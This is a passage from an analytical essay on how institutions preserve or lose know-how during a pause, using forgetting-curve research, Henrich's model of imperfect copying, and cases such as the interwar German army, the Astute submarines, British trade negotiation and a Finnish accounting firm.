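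Skill decay could also make a cadre's transactive memory misleading. Ten officials who have been idle for five years may remember that one of them was the quickest at finding the page in a medical file that did not fit with the rest. They might keep sending that colleague the hardest files without noticing that the colleague had become slow. Asking what each person used to be good at would reinforce the mistake, so they would need to see one another work on real or realistic claims.

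Before the office takes its first claims, veterans and recruits could practise on some together, discuss what each person can do now, and divide the work without assuming that a recruit will take over a former official's role. To test whether this helps, the office could have half its teams do it and the other half start immediately with the old division of labour. After a month, officials who don't know which teams had prepared together could check a sample of decisions from both groups.

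## How small can a retained group be before its know-how decays?

A small group can lose know-how when members leave, when those who stay get out of practice, or when newcomers learn less than their teachers knew. Simple arithmetic shows how much damage departures can do. Economists have measured forgetting in factories, and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich has modelled what happens when people copy a skill imperfectly.

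### When members leave

Suppose, for illustration, that the invented benefits office closes and keeps 20 of its 200 staff. Two hundred people can form 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 working pairs, but 20 people can form only 190. Keeping a tenth of the staff therefore preserves less than 1 per cent of the possible pairs.

Most of those 19,900 pairs never work together, so counting them all overstates the loss. If the office has 20 teams of ten, and the cooperation that matters happens within teams, only 900 pairs count. Keeping two whole teams preserves 90 of them.

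The office might instead keep one person from each team, which preserves none of these pairs but covers 20 specialities. If each of the 20 people has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, each has a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of still being there after five years. The office can expect to have about 12 specialities left by then. The chance that it still has all 20 is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 per cent.

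A group of the same size can preserve its know-how far better if its members' knowledge overlaps, or if they train successors before they leave. In the table, a post stays empty if its holder leaves without a trained successor.

| How the office arranges its 20 people | Specialities left after five years, on average | Chance that all 20 are left |
|---|---|---|
| One speciality each, no successors | 11.8 | 0.003% |
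| Ten pairs, each sharing two specialities, no successors | 16.6 | 16% |
| One speciality each, nine in ten leavers train a successor | 19.0 | 37% |
| Ten pairs, each sharing two specialities, nine in ten leavers train a successor | Almost 20 | 98% |

How the office organises its cadre can therefore matter more than how many people it keeps. But the last row is optimistic, because officials of a similar age may all retire within a few years of one another, and a successor trained during a hiatus may never have decided a real claim.

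A group also has to plan for overlap in what its members know, because efficient groups tend to lose it. In *An Initial Dynamic Model of Transactive Memory Systems*, Anderson and Lewis (2005) simulated how a group's transactive memory develops. They found that it can make individuals so specialised that the group later becomes less productive.

### How fast organisations forget

Economists usually study forgetting in factories that make the same product many times, because they can count the hours of work that go into each one. The hours usually fall as the factory gains experience:

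hours per unit = *A* × *K*⁻ᵇ

Here *K* is the factory's stock of experience, *A* is a constant, and *b* measures how quickly the factory learns. The simplest version counts everything the factory has ever made as experience. To allow for forgetting, researchers let some of the stock disappear each month:

*K* this month = *λ* × *K* last month + output this month

If *λ* is 0.95, the factory loses 5 per cent of its experience each month. Researchers look for the value of *λ* that best predicts the recorded hours. Slow periods are the most informative. A factory's total past output never falls, so if each unit takes longer to make after a slow period, a *λ* below 1 fits better. However, anything else that raises hours in a slow period, such as a switch to a more complicated product, can look like forgetting.

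The best-known estimates of how fast know-how decays come from American shipyards in the Second World War, many of which built the same cargo vessel, the Liberty ship. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) found that the yards quickly lost knowledge gained through production, so their total past output greatly overstated how much they still knew. The blogger kingcnut, in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, quotes the researcher César Hidalgo, who puts their estimate of the loss at 15 to 25 per cent a month and a later estimate by the economist Peter Thompson at 3 to 6 per cent.

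These rates have very different consequences for a factory that stops work for a year. The last column of the table assumes that doubling a factory's experience reduces its hours per unit by 20 per cent.

| Experience lost each month | Experience left after a year | Extra hours per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3% | About 200% |
| 15% | 14% | 87% |
| 6% | 48% | 27% |
| 3% | 69% | 12% |

Even the low rates of forgetting may be too high. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used the original records in the National Archives to control for changes in what the yards were building. He concluded that the rate of forgetting was much lower than earlier studies had reported and "may well be zero".

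The shipyards may also have learned less than people thought. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that the rise in output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, coincided with more capital equipment and lower quality. The yard's ships became more likely to develop fractures that endangered their crews. If a yard became faster by buying machinery or accepting worse ships, it had gained less know-how to lose.

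Aircraft production gives somewhat better evidence of forgetting. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) found that experience also depreciated in the production of Lockheed's L-1011 airliner. The hours needed to build each aircraft fell at first, then rose after Lockheed cut production.

But production can also stop without much forgetting. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes research on costs before and after strikes at the factories that made the L-1011 and MD-80 airliners. Costs rose slightly around each strike, then quickly returned to normal. Supervisors and managers took over production-line work during the strikes, and the economists suggest that an organisation forgets less if its managers know how to do the work.

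During the strike, a minority of the staff seems to have helped preserve the factory's know-how by doing the job themselves, which is encouraging for a retained group. But the rest of the workforce comes back after a strike. The evidence suggests that a few people can keep a function going for a while, but it doesn't show that they could rebuild it with recruits.

None of these estimates separates the know-how lost because people left from the know-how lost through skill decay among those who stayed. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* does so using records of ambulance companies and their staff, and finds that turnover had about twice the effect of skill decay. But the paramedics who stayed were still treating patients, so skill decay would probably account for a larger share of the loss if work stopped completely.

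### Henrich's model of imperfect copying

Over a longer hiatus, the original members have to pass on what they know. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled how a population could gradually lose a skill while passing it on, even if everyone tried to learn from the best person available.

In his model, *N* people each try to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most do worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment. In the next round, everyone copies the best of them. A large group is more likely to include someone who equals or surpasses the old expert, so it can make up for most learners' losses.

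The model needs two quantities to describe how people copy:

- ***α*, the copying loss:** how far the most common result falls below the expert's skill.
- ***β*, the spread:** how much learners' results differ from one another.

Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Its average is *βε* above its most common value, where *ε* is a constant of about 0.577. The best of *N* results is on average *β*(*ε* + ln *N*) above the most common value, so the best person is ahead of the group's average by *β* ln *N*.

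When everyone copies that person, their results fall short by *α* − *βε* on average. The group's average skill therefore changes in each round by

*β* ln *N* − (*α* − *βε*) = −*α* + *β*(*ε* + ln *N*)

The group breaks even when this change is zero. Solving for *N* gives the break-even size:

*N** = exp(*α*/*β* − *ε*)

The break-even size is exp(4.423), or about 83 learners, if *α*/*β* is 5, and about 616 if the ratio is 7. Each increase of 1 in the ratio multiplies the break-even size by about 2.7, so skills that are moderately harder to copy need a much larger group.

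Wide variation among learners helps in this model because it makes an outstanding result more likely. If everyone makes the same mistakes, nobody is good enough to correct them for the next round.

If all 200 officials in the benefits office were learning a skill with a ratio of 5, their average skill would rise by about 0.9*β* each round. With only 20 officials, it would fall by about 1.4*β*. The 20 could sustain only skills with a ratio below about 3.6. A cadre could therefore preserve the simpler parts of the job while gradually losing the harder ones.

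Henrich developed the model to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tools when Europeans arrived, while mainland Australians had almost all of these and hundreds more. Rising seas had cut Tasmania off from the mainland between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Tasmanian bone tools grew rarer over several thousand years and disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period, which fits the model's prediction that a smaller population can lose complex skills while getting better at simple ones.

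*N* is the number of people who learn from one another, not the number in a particular place. Henrich estimated that *N* was about 800 in Tasmania's population of 4,000. He excluded children and older people and assumed that men and women learned different skills. A cadre of 20 that regularly worked with officials elsewhere could have an *N* well above 20, but a large office may have only a few people learning any one speciality.

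### Objections to the model

The anthropologist Dwight Read doubts that the Tasmanians suffered a harmful loss. In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), he argues that their tools met their needs. He thinks people more often give up a skill because their way of getting food or their technology has changed than because they have too few experts to copy. Institutions also drop skills on purpose, and not just for lack of teachers. For example, an office may stop teaching people to use a paper filing system after it buys a database.

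In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues question both the model and its evidence. They point out that the only tools Tasmanians definitely stopped making were bone points, made by breaking long bones and rubbing the ends on something rough. Tasmanians kept making baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which were harder to make.

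Vaesen and colleagues also report simulations in which learners did not all copy the best person. When learners copied the most common behaviour, or only their own parent, population size had no effect on skill. When they copied people at random, population size affected skill only within a certain range. The model also leaves out practice, though a group could make up for losing its best members by spending more time learning.

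One review examined eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible influence on the complexity of a society's tools or culture. Six found no effect of population size.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that many of those studies counted the people in each society when they should have counted the people who shared information. They also say that learners need not always copy the best person. In an extended model, people sometimes copy the best person and otherwise copy their parents. Skill then changes more slowly, but the break-even size stays the same.

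The reply about counting is fair, though it makes the theory harder to test, since nobody knows exactly who learned from whom in the distant past. The extended model is less convincing because it assumes a loss of skill when people copy the best person but, oddly, no average loss when children copy their parents.

### Experiments on group size

Laboratory experiments avoid the uncertainty about who learned from whom. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes a 2013 experiment in which Maxime Derex and colleagues put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 to play a computer game. The students watched demonstrations of how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, which could earn more points. They then chose which to make in each of 15 rounds. After each round, they could see the other group members' scores and study the steps behind one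 of those members' designs.

According to a *Nature* news story reproduced on the website Madan, the larger groups were more likely to be making both nets and arrowheads at the end. They also preserved the quality of the original net and improved on the arrowhead.

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had performed worse. They compared each group with what they would expect if people in large groups behaved like people in small ones. Derex and colleagues (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, objected to how they had estimated that behaviour. On their own estimate, a person playing alone would have had a 20 per cent chance of making nets in the last round. If members acted independently, the chance that at least one person in a group of *n* was still making them would be

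1 − 0.8ⁿ

The chance that at least one member can still do the difficult task is 36 per cent for a group of two and 97 per cent for a group of 16. Derex and colleagues found that individuals in larger groups were also somewhat more likely to make nets, but this difference was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit of size in the experiment therefore seems to come from larger groups being more likely to include somebody who can do the task, even if their members are no better than anyone else. The same arithmetic applies to the benefits office's specialities.

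Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) tested the effect of having more teachers. They set up chains of ten "generations", in which each participant could learn from either one or five members of the previous generation. In one experiment, beginners learned to use image-editing software. Performance improved over the generations when learners had five teachers, but not when they had one. In another, the first generation was trained to tie complicated knots, and later generations lost the skill faster when each learner had only one teacher.

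Five teachers are far fewer than the hundreds that Henrich's formula can require. An institution with a small cadre could therefore benefit from having each recruit learn from several veterans instead of one. The drawback is that the veterans would need to share their specialities, as in the overlapping pairs above.

### Why there is no universal minimum

The model fits office work better where little is recorded, because its learners can copy only the latest expert, and each round of mistakes adds to the last. In a benefits office, a recruit who misunderstands a veteran can check old case files, recordings and model answers if the office has kept them. Even incomplete records can stop many mistakes from accumulating.

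Teaching can also reduce the copying loss. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* reports an experiment in which people learned to tie knots, each learning from one of three sources: the finished knot, its intermediate stages or an experienced partner. A partner helped with the most complex knots but not the simpler ones. The office could therefore use written instructions for easy tasks and save its veterans' time for the hard ones. However, too much standardisation might reduce the spread in recruits' results as well as the average loss, so that fewer recruits surpass their teachers.

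The model also requires learners to recognise who is best. This may be possible with fishing nets but is much harder with an official's judgement of whether someone can cook "reliably", where part of the aim is to decide claims as other officials do. Henrich and colleagues cite an experiment in which people copied the majority more often when they needed to coordinate with others. That is closer to how an office maintains a shared standard. In the simulations that Vaesen and colleagues describe, copying the majority removed the link between group size and skill.

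Finally, skill in the model declines only when people pass it on. If the office kept the same ten officials for five years and hired nobody, the model would predict no loss, even if they forgot much of their work. The factory studies measure forgetting over months and years, but mostly in organisations that kept working, so nobody can simply add a depreciation rate to Henrich's formula to find out how large a cadre should be.

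An institution could still estimate the break-even size for one skill that it can measure. It would have veterans train recruits, then give everyone the same realistic test. In Henrich's model, the average shortfall is *α* − *βε*, so the formula becomes

*N** = exp(average shortfall / *β*)

If recruits scored 10 marks below their teachers on average and *β* was 5 marks, the break-even size would be about 7 people. If *β* was 2 marks, it would be about 148. Two skills in the same office could easily differ by this much, so an institution may need a different minimum for each skill. It might be better to improve the training and test the recruits again before deciding how many people to keep.

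## Have small retained groups ever brought a lost capability back?

The German army is the closest to a clear success. The victors of the First World War cut it to 100,000 men, and Germany expanded it to several million in the 1930s. Other revivals have been slower or more troubled. Britain resumed designing nuclear submarines after a long gap, and negotiating trade agreements after a much longer one. When a Finnish company gave up the software that did part of its accounts, it had to go back to doing that work by hand.

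These cases differ in what the institution kept, how long the hiatus lasted, what real work continued, how long revival took, and how much help came from outside.

### The German army after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers, in seven infantry and three cavalry divisions. Germany's peacetime army in 1914 had been roughly eight times as large. The treaty also abolished conscription and prohibited tanks, military aircraft and the Great General Staff, the body of officers that had planned Germany's campaigns.

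The Allies wanted to stop Germany from building up a reserve by briefly training large numbers of men and sending them home. The treaty therefore required soldiers to enlist for 12 years and new officers to serve for 25, and let no more than 5 per cent leave early in any year. This unintentionally helped Germany, because the Reichswehr, as the new force was called, became an army of professionals with plenty of time to learn.

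Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the German army from 1920 to 1926, planned for a later expansion. He wanted each man to be able to do the job above his own, so that a private could lead a squad and a junior officer could command a larger unit. He also had officers study the lessons of the First World War. According to the historian James Corum's *The Roots of Blitzkrieg* (1992), more than 400 officers eventually served on 57 committees, and their conclusions went into new manuals that the army used in training.

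The Reichswehr is the strongest counterexample to the claim that a small group cannot preserve an institution's know-how. But it was a complete army in miniature, not a few experts kept on after everyone else had left. Its infantry, cavalry, artillery, engineers, signallers and medical staff trained together every year, which preserved the working relationships between specialists as well as their individual skills. It also recruited throughout, and by 1933 many of its junior officers had never fought in the First World War but had learned their trade from people who had.

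The army did not fight during these years, so its practice was incomplete. But peacetime armies everywhere spend most of their time training, so ordinary soldiering was hardly interrupted. The interruption was in running a mass army and using the prohibited weapons. German soldiers practised with dummy tanks made of wood or canvas on car frames. To practise with real tanks and military aircraft, they needed a foreign partner, and the Soviet Union secretly let Germany run a flying school at Lipetsk from 1925 and a tank school near Kazan from 1929. Both closed in 1933.

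The German army expanded very fast. At the end of 1933 it was planning for a peacetime strength of 300,000. In March 1935 Hitler reintroduced conscription and announced an army of 36 divisions. When war began in September 1939, Germany mobilised about a hundred divisions and some 3.7 million men, including those training replacements.

The army's expansion spread the original officers thinly. The Reichswehr had one officer for every 25 men. Even if all 4,000 of these officers had still been serving in the army in 1939, there would have been one for every 925 men, but several hundred had gone to the new air force and others had retired. The army filled the gap by promoting sergeants, recalling retired officers, taking over militarised police units and, in 1938, absorbing the Austrian army. It also shortened officer training.

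The army was also short of trained reservists. Germans called the men born between 1901 and 1913 the "white years", because they had been too young for the First World War and had come of age when there was no conscription. The professionals' skill could not make up for a whole generation without training. Many of the divisions of 1939 also went to war without all their assigned vehicles and weapons.

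The results were uneven. Williamson Murray's *The German Response to Victory in Poland* (1981) describes how the German high command, after winning the 1939 campaign in a few weeks, judged that many units had performed badly and spent the following winter retraining them. This is a good sign that the cadre had preserved the ability to recognise poor work, even after a victory, and the knowledge of how to correct it.

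The cadre also had a lot of help at home. Millions of First World War veterans were still alive, and many had kept up some military habits in paramilitary groups. The government spent on rearmament at a rate few institutions reviving a function could match. A well-run cadre was probably necessary for such a rapid expansion, but far from sufficient.

### How many submarine designers to keep

In the 2000s the US Navy faced its first gap between submarine designs since nuclear submarines were invented. Until then, each new design had begun before the previous one was finished, so designers could move from one to the next. The Navy asked the research organisation RAND how many designers it should pay to keep until the next design began. RAND answered in *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007).

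RAND built a computer model of the workforce at the two shipyards that had designed nuclear submarines, Electric Boat and Newport News. At each step, the model adds new recruits, removes people who retire, resign or lose their jobs, and makes the rest more productive as they gain experience. If too few experienced people are available when a design begins, work piles up and the design finishes late. RAND assumed that the next design would begin in 2014, last 15 years and need about 35 million hours of work.

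| | Electric Boat | Newport News |
|---|---|---|
| Delay if the yard keeps only the staff it has work for | About 3 years | About 7 years |
| Cheapest number of designers and engineers to keep | 800 | 1,050 |
| Cost of keeping them busy until the design begins | $0.6 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Total cost, including the new design | $3.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Total cost if the yard keeps only the staff it has work for | $3.9 billion | $5.8 billion |

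Newport News had more to lose because its other design work, on an aircraft carrier, was due to end about when the submarine design would begin. Electric Boat expected to have work for at least 400 designers throughout.

These groups are large. RAND estimates that designing a submarine takes 15,000 to 20,000 person-years, or an average of 1,000 to 1,330 people over 15 years. The cheapest policy for Electric Boat was to keep 60 to 80 per cent of that average. A yard could keep far fewer people and still recover, but it would face delays and retraining later.

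The number is also uncertain because it depends on RAND's assumptions about hiring, productivity and resignations. Slightly more optimistic assumptions lowered the best number for Electric Boat to 650, and slightly more pessimistic ones raised it to 1,000.

The mix of people also mattered. RAND recommended keeping some people from every skill group so that someone could teach each group's skills. About a tenth of the technical skills took ten years of work to develop. Some, such as making a submarine quiet or able to withstand explosions, were hard to find in other industries.

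RAND did not count designers who supported submarines already in service, although they had similar training. Both shipyards believed that people who spent more than a year on support work began to lose their proficiency in new design. Support staff solve problems in one part of an existing vessel, whereas designers of a new class make all the parts fit together. This is only the yards' opinion, and RAND acknowledged that leaving these people out might be too cautious. But if the yards were right, a retained group can lose its skill in new design even while working full time on existing submarines.

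Several hundred spare designers would then need work for years. They could improve the existing class, design a submarine that nobody would build, work on other ships or help an ally. RAND thought that none of these would keep their skills as sharp as designing a real submarine. It preferred to avoid the gap by starting the next design in 2009 and spreading the work over 20 years. At Electric Boat this would cost $2.9 billion, about 17 per cent less than keeping 800 people until 2014. One risk of starting early was that some of the technology might be out of date by the time the first vessel went to sea.

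All these figures are untested forecasts. The shipyards supplied most of the data, and they stood to gain if the Navy paid them to keep their staff. On the other hand, the model assumes that a yard can always find the people it needs, however far its workforce has shrunk. If some skills had disappeared completely, letting people go would have cost more than forecast.

RAND had better evidence about restarting production, from an earlier study of 11 aircraft programmes. The first delivery came between 10 and 40 months after the restart. The first aircraft built after the restart took more hours than the last one before the stoppage, but fewer than the first one the programme ever built. Manufacturers had evidently forgotten some of what they had learned, but not all of it.

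### Britain's Astute submarines

Britain had already been through a gap in submarine design that nobody had planned for. In *Learning from Experience, Volume III* (2011), RAND reviewed the Astute class of nuclear-powered attack submarines, which Britain ordered in March 1997, almost 20 years after its designers had worked on the previous class, the Vanguard.

The gap in building was much shorter. The shipyard at Barrow, in north-west England, launched the last Vanguard submarine in 1998, a year after the Astute contract was signed. So the yard still had people who were finishing nuclear submarines, but few who had recently designed one. Its workforce had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000.

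The yard had filled some of the gap by designing and building surface ships. RAND considered this a poor substitute, because surface ships are much simpler and less tightly packed than submarines. When the Astute contract arrived, the yard also needed its remaining designers for a navy oil tanker and amphibious ships.

The government had meanwhile decided that private industry should take over much of the Ministry of Defence's work. In earlier programmes the ministry had employed hundreds of engineers and designers and kept about 50 people at the yard to oversee the work, but it now cut that group to four. Officials expected the ministry's experts to follow their responsibilities to the private sector, but many retired or changed careers.

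Britain had kept more know-how than the programme used. The company that won the contract, GEC-Marconi, had never designed a submarine. It bought the Barrow yard during the bidding but based its design team in Farnborough, hundreds of kilometres away. Relations between the two were tense, and the yard's experienced Vanguard designers did not join the team. A dockyard in Plymouth also had people with long experience of refitting nuclear submarines, but the builders did not involve them in testing the new one.

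The yard at Barrow had lost many of its experienced workers, and some of the missing knowledge had never been in the drawings. Its craftsmen were used to drawings with little detail, and relied on years of experience to decide how to build what was shown. For the Astute, designers used three-dimensional computer models to produce drawings that specified the steps and processes to follow. These drawings caused confusion and delay at first, because the workers had to learn to follow them and the designers had to learn what the workers needed.

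By August 2002 the programme was more than three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget. The following year the ministry arranged for Electric Boat to help. About 100 of its designers and managers worked on the Astute, roughly a dozen of them at Barrow and the others in the United States, connected by a secure data link. They set up the design software, produced detailed drawings and taught the yard newer ways of assembling a submarine in sections. One of them eventually became the project's director.

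The navy commissioned HMS Astute in August 2010, more than 13 years after the contract. In 2009, auditors put the first submarine 57 months behind schedule and the cost of the contract 53 per cent above the original price.

Not all of this was due to lost know-how. The contract had too small a reserve for unexpected costs. It also tied the yard's pay to the amount of pipe and cable installed, so workers put in pipes before the design was complete and later had to rip them out. The yard changed owners three times in less than five years, and inflation was higher than expected.

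RAND's figures for earlier programmes also show that submarine designs can overrun badly even when the designers have never stopped work. The design of the American Seawolf class, which followed no gap, went 212 per cent over budget and 107 per cent over schedule. Astute's design overran by less, at 112 per cent over budget and 84 per cent over schedule.

The kind of help Britain needed is better evidence of lost knowledge. The ministry had to find people in another country who had recently done the work, because money alone would not have produced drawings the yard could build from.

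RAND thought the government's mistake was to set a budget and a schedule as if there had been no gap. It did not conclude that Britain should have avoided the gap at any price. In *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1*, Schank, Riposo and colleagues (2005) had already recommended that Britain keep a core of designers, engineers and draughtsmen when there was little work for them, and collaborate with other countries.

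### British trade negotiation

Britain stopped negotiating its own trade agreements when it joined the European Economic Community in 1973, because the European Commission negotiated for all member countries. In June 2016, 43 years later, Britain voted to leave the European Union and had to prepare to negotiate for itself again.

Britain had almost no trade negotiators when it voted to leave the EU. In July 2016 Oliver Letwin, the minister in charge of the first preparations for leaving, told a parliamentary committee that the country had none, because the EU had been doing the negotiating. The government created a Department for International Trade that month, which began with about 45 people working on trade policy.

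These two accounts are compatible. The 45 had some relevant experience, since British officials had regularly met their counterparts from other member countries to comment on what the Commission was doing. They could discuss a negotiation much as an insider would, which is close to what Collins calls interactional expertise. But they had not negotiated with another government themselves, deciding what to concede and when, and taking responsibility for the result.

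The Britons who had done this worked for the Commission, and three British politicians had been in charge of European trade policy. Britain still had no team of its own, because the officials had careers in Brussels and the government in London had no power to call them home.

The department therefore recruited people, mostly from elsewhere in the civil service but also from law and business, and its trade policy staff grew to several hundred within a few years. In 2017 it appointed Crawford Falconer, who had represented New Zealand at the World Trade Organization, as its chief trade negotiation adviser. Within days of the referendum, New Zealand had offered to lend Britain negotiators.

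The first trade agreements were the easiest because Britain wanted to keep the terms it already had with dozens of countries through the EU, and most of those countries wanted the same. Negotiators could copy most of the existing text and concentrate on the parts that no longer made sense, which gave new staff some practice on real agreements before they had to negotiate a new one from scratch. Britain signed its first entirely new agreement, with Australia, in December 2021, about five and a half years after the referendum.

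In the same month the National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, published *Progress with trade negotiations*. The office recognised that the department had built up a negotiating capability quickly, and warned that holding several complicated negotiations at once would strain that capability.

It is much harder to say whether Britain negotiated *well*. George Eustice, environment secretary during the negotiations, told Parliament in November 2022 that the Australian agreement was "not actually a very good deal" for Britain. He complained that the government had weakened its position by setting itself a deadline. An experienced team might have resisted the deadline, but ministers might have overruled them. The government expected the agreement to raise national income by less than 0.1 per cent, but Australia is distant and accounts for a small share of British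 trade, so even brilliant negotiators could not have gained much.

Missing know-how is harder to notice in a trade agreement than in a submarine that does not work. A trade agreement can come into force even if its negotiators missed something, and no one can compare it with the agreement a more experienced team would have reached. An institution that has revived a function like trade negotiation may therefore believe it has recovered more of its know-how than it has.

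The British case still counts against a strict rule that a lost function cannot return without a retained group of experts. Britain had hardly anyone who had negotiated a trade agreement, yet within six years it was negotiating them. It could do so because other countries had kept practising the skill, had published their agreements and were willing to let their experts work for Britain.

### Accountants who lost their software

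In the last case, nobody left. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish accounting firm with almost 1,000 employees. For years the firm had used a specialised program to track its business clients' fixed assets, such as machines and buildings. In 2015 it replaced the program with a general accounting system that left much of this work to people.

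The task is difficult in Finland because a company may write off the cost of a machine at one rate in its accounts and another on its tax forms. For a €10,000 machine, it might write off €2,000 in its accounts in the first year and €2,500 for tax. Someone has to record the €500 difference for that machine. Over many machines and years, small mistakes can add up to a large discrepancy that is very hard to trace.

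The old program calculated these differences and filled in the tax forms. The accountants only had to enter the details of each asset. They trusted the results because neither the tax office nor the auditors had complained. They paid little attention in training sessions on new tax rules because they knew the developer would update the program. The program could also explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely used that feature.

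After the change, the accountants several times did not know how to calculate or report a write-off. The most serious failure went unnoticed at first. The company's balance sheets stopped matching, and the accountants eventually discovered that nobody had been assigning the differences to individual assets for two years. The old program had done this automatically, and the accountants had not known that it needed doing. Somebody had dismissed the function as a luxury while the company was choosing the new system. This is the same problem as the post room routine in the invented benefits office.

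One of the accountants had done the work by hand before the program arrived and had forgotten how, while another had joined later and never learned. Both had handled fixed assets for years, so an institution that counts its retained experts by job title or length of service could easily treat them as equivalent.

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, returned to the company and explained how this could happen without anybody noticing. Doing the job by hand had forced the accountants to follow each step, keep up with the rules and check the results. As they relied more on the program, they did less of all three, which made them less able to manage without it and so more reliant on it. Because the program worked well, nothing revealed the loss until the company removed the program.

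The accountants recovered by studying the regulations and working through difficult cases together. They also copied the layout of the old program's tax reports into spreadsheets and compared their own calculations with past results, which they could still look up in the old program. They wrote manuals for themselves and for newcomers. The company sent them on courses and paid the old program's developer for advice on the hardest cases.

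Rinta-Kahila and colleagues do not say exactly how long this took, but the company was still struggling with the work when they began their interviews in late 2016, more than a year after the change. One accountant who had mostly done ordinary bookkeeping now spent most of her time on fixed assets and disliked it. The decision also frustrated her manager, but he saw some value in it as a return to the roots, because his staff understood their work again and could tell when a number looked wrong.

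The evidence comes from one company. The 2018 paper relies mainly on three people who had used both systems, and the later one on 25 interviews with 16 people, most of whom were not directly affected. Participants described their own skills from memory, and nobody had tested them before or after. The papers also give different figures for how long the company had used the program, more than a decade in the first and seven years in the second.

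Even so, this case isolates the effect of disuse, which the others do not. The accountants lost the skill because they had stopped using it, although they stayed in the same jobs, dealt with the same clients and saw the results every year. The company kept its staff, so the loss was not caused by people leaving or teams breaking up.

### What separates the better outcomes from the worse

| | What the institution kept | Hiatus | Real work that continued | Time to revive | Outside help |
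|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German army | A complete army of 100,000 | About 15 years without conscription | Almost everything except war and the prohibited weapons | About 6 years | Secret training in the Soviet Union |
| Astute submarines | About 3,000 shipyard staff, with few current designers | Almost 20 years between designs | Finishing older submarines, building surface ships | 13 years from contract to commissioning | About 100 people from Electric Boat |
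| Trade negotiation | About 45 policy staff | 43 years | Commenting on the EU's negotiations | 5½ years to the first entirely new agreement | A chief adviser from New Zealand, and existing EU agreements to copy |
| Accounting | All the staff | 7 to 10 years or more | Entering data and filing the results | More than a year | Courses, and advice from the software's developer |

The number of people kept is a poor guide to whether a capability survives or returns. The accounting firm lost the skill even though it kept everyone, while Britain had a working team of trade negotiators within a few years after keeping almost none. A formula for the smallest viable group, like the ones in the models of imperfect copying, would not have predicted either result.

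The work the retained people did seems to matter more. German soldiers spent the 1920s doing most of what soldiers in a larger army would do. Three other groups did work related to the missing function but not its central part. The staff at Barrow built submarines without designing them, the British trade officials discussed negotiations without conducting them, and the Finnish accountants filed calculations without making them. Their job titles may have made this hard to see. The nuclear laboratories' stockpile work falls somewhere in between, since it involved real weapons but no new designs or tests.

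The German case does not fully fit this explanation. The army had practised least with tanks, yet by 1940 its tank divisions were among its most effective, possibly because every army was still working out how to use tanks and Germany had no established standard to fall behind. A break probably does less harm in a field where those who kept working learned little in the meantime.

It also mattered whether anyone used the know-how that remained. The Reichswehr expanded by promoting its existing members to command the new units. The Astute programme made little use of experienced designers and dockyard staff. Keeping experts achieves little if the people in charge of the revival work somewhere else and do not consult them.

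All of these institutions needed outsiders, and the most useful outsiders were usually still doing the work. Electric Boat had recently designed submarines, New Zealand had never stopped negotiating, and the software developer still handled fixed assets every day. Britain's Los Alamos veterans had no such help in 1947 because the Americans had cut them off. An institution planning to pause a function could therefore gain more from staying on good terms with a counterpart that still performs it than from adding a few people to the group it retains. This won't help if all its counterparts give up the function at the same time.

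Four cases are very weak support for a general rule. Suppose two of them count as better outcomes and two as worse, and consider a feature that has no effect whatever but happens to be present in two of the four. There are six ways to choose two cases from four, so the feature has a one in six chance of matching the better outcomes exactly. With five such features, if they are independent, the chance that at least one of them matches is

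1 − (5/6)⁵ ≈ 0.60

The table has five columns, so anyone looking for an explanation in it would probably find one even if none of the features mattered.

It is also unclear which outcomes were better. The German army was rebuilt quickly, but with almost unlimited money, and the Astute submarine, though late, is far more complicated than a set of accounts. The times taken to revive an army, a submarine design and a tax calculation are not comparable, so comparisons within a single case deserve more weight than those between cases. Barrow could still finish submarines when it struggled to design one, which is informative because the yard, the country and the product were the same.

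The cases are also not a fair sample. The Reichswehr is famous because it expanded so quickly, and RAND reviewed the Astute because so much had gone wrong. Institutions that revived a function without difficulty had little reason to invite researchers in, and those that tried and gave up may have left no record. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, finds the same problem with AI systems that organisations have withdrawn. Reporters described in detail how a recruitment program at Amazon had discriminated against women, but there is almost no public evidence of how the company's recruiters worked after Amazon withdrew it. Frimpong argues that human skills do not simply return when a system is withdrawn, but he relies on the Finnish accounting study for this, so his claim is not separate evidence.

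A more reliable study would start with a list of functions that institutions had stopped carrying out and choose cases from it before anyone knew how the revivals had turned out. Public bodies that have taken services back from private contractors might provide enough cases. Researchers could record how many experienced staff each body had kept and what those people had been doing, then compare cost, delays and the number of mistakes in the first few years.

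## Can records or AI systems hand the know-how back?

The Finnish accountants relearned part of their work by comparing their own calculations with results stored in the old program. Other institutions with few experienced people left might also try to learn from their archives, or from an AI system that had taken over the work. The American nuclear weapons programme has depended on archives both for a material it had hardly documented and for a factory that had documented almost everything.

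### A material that nobody fully understood

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads. A plant in Tennessee stopped making it around 1990, and the government later dismantled the production line, leaving only a small pilot plant for test batches. In 2000 the government began a programme to refurbish one of those warheads, the W76, and needed a new supply.

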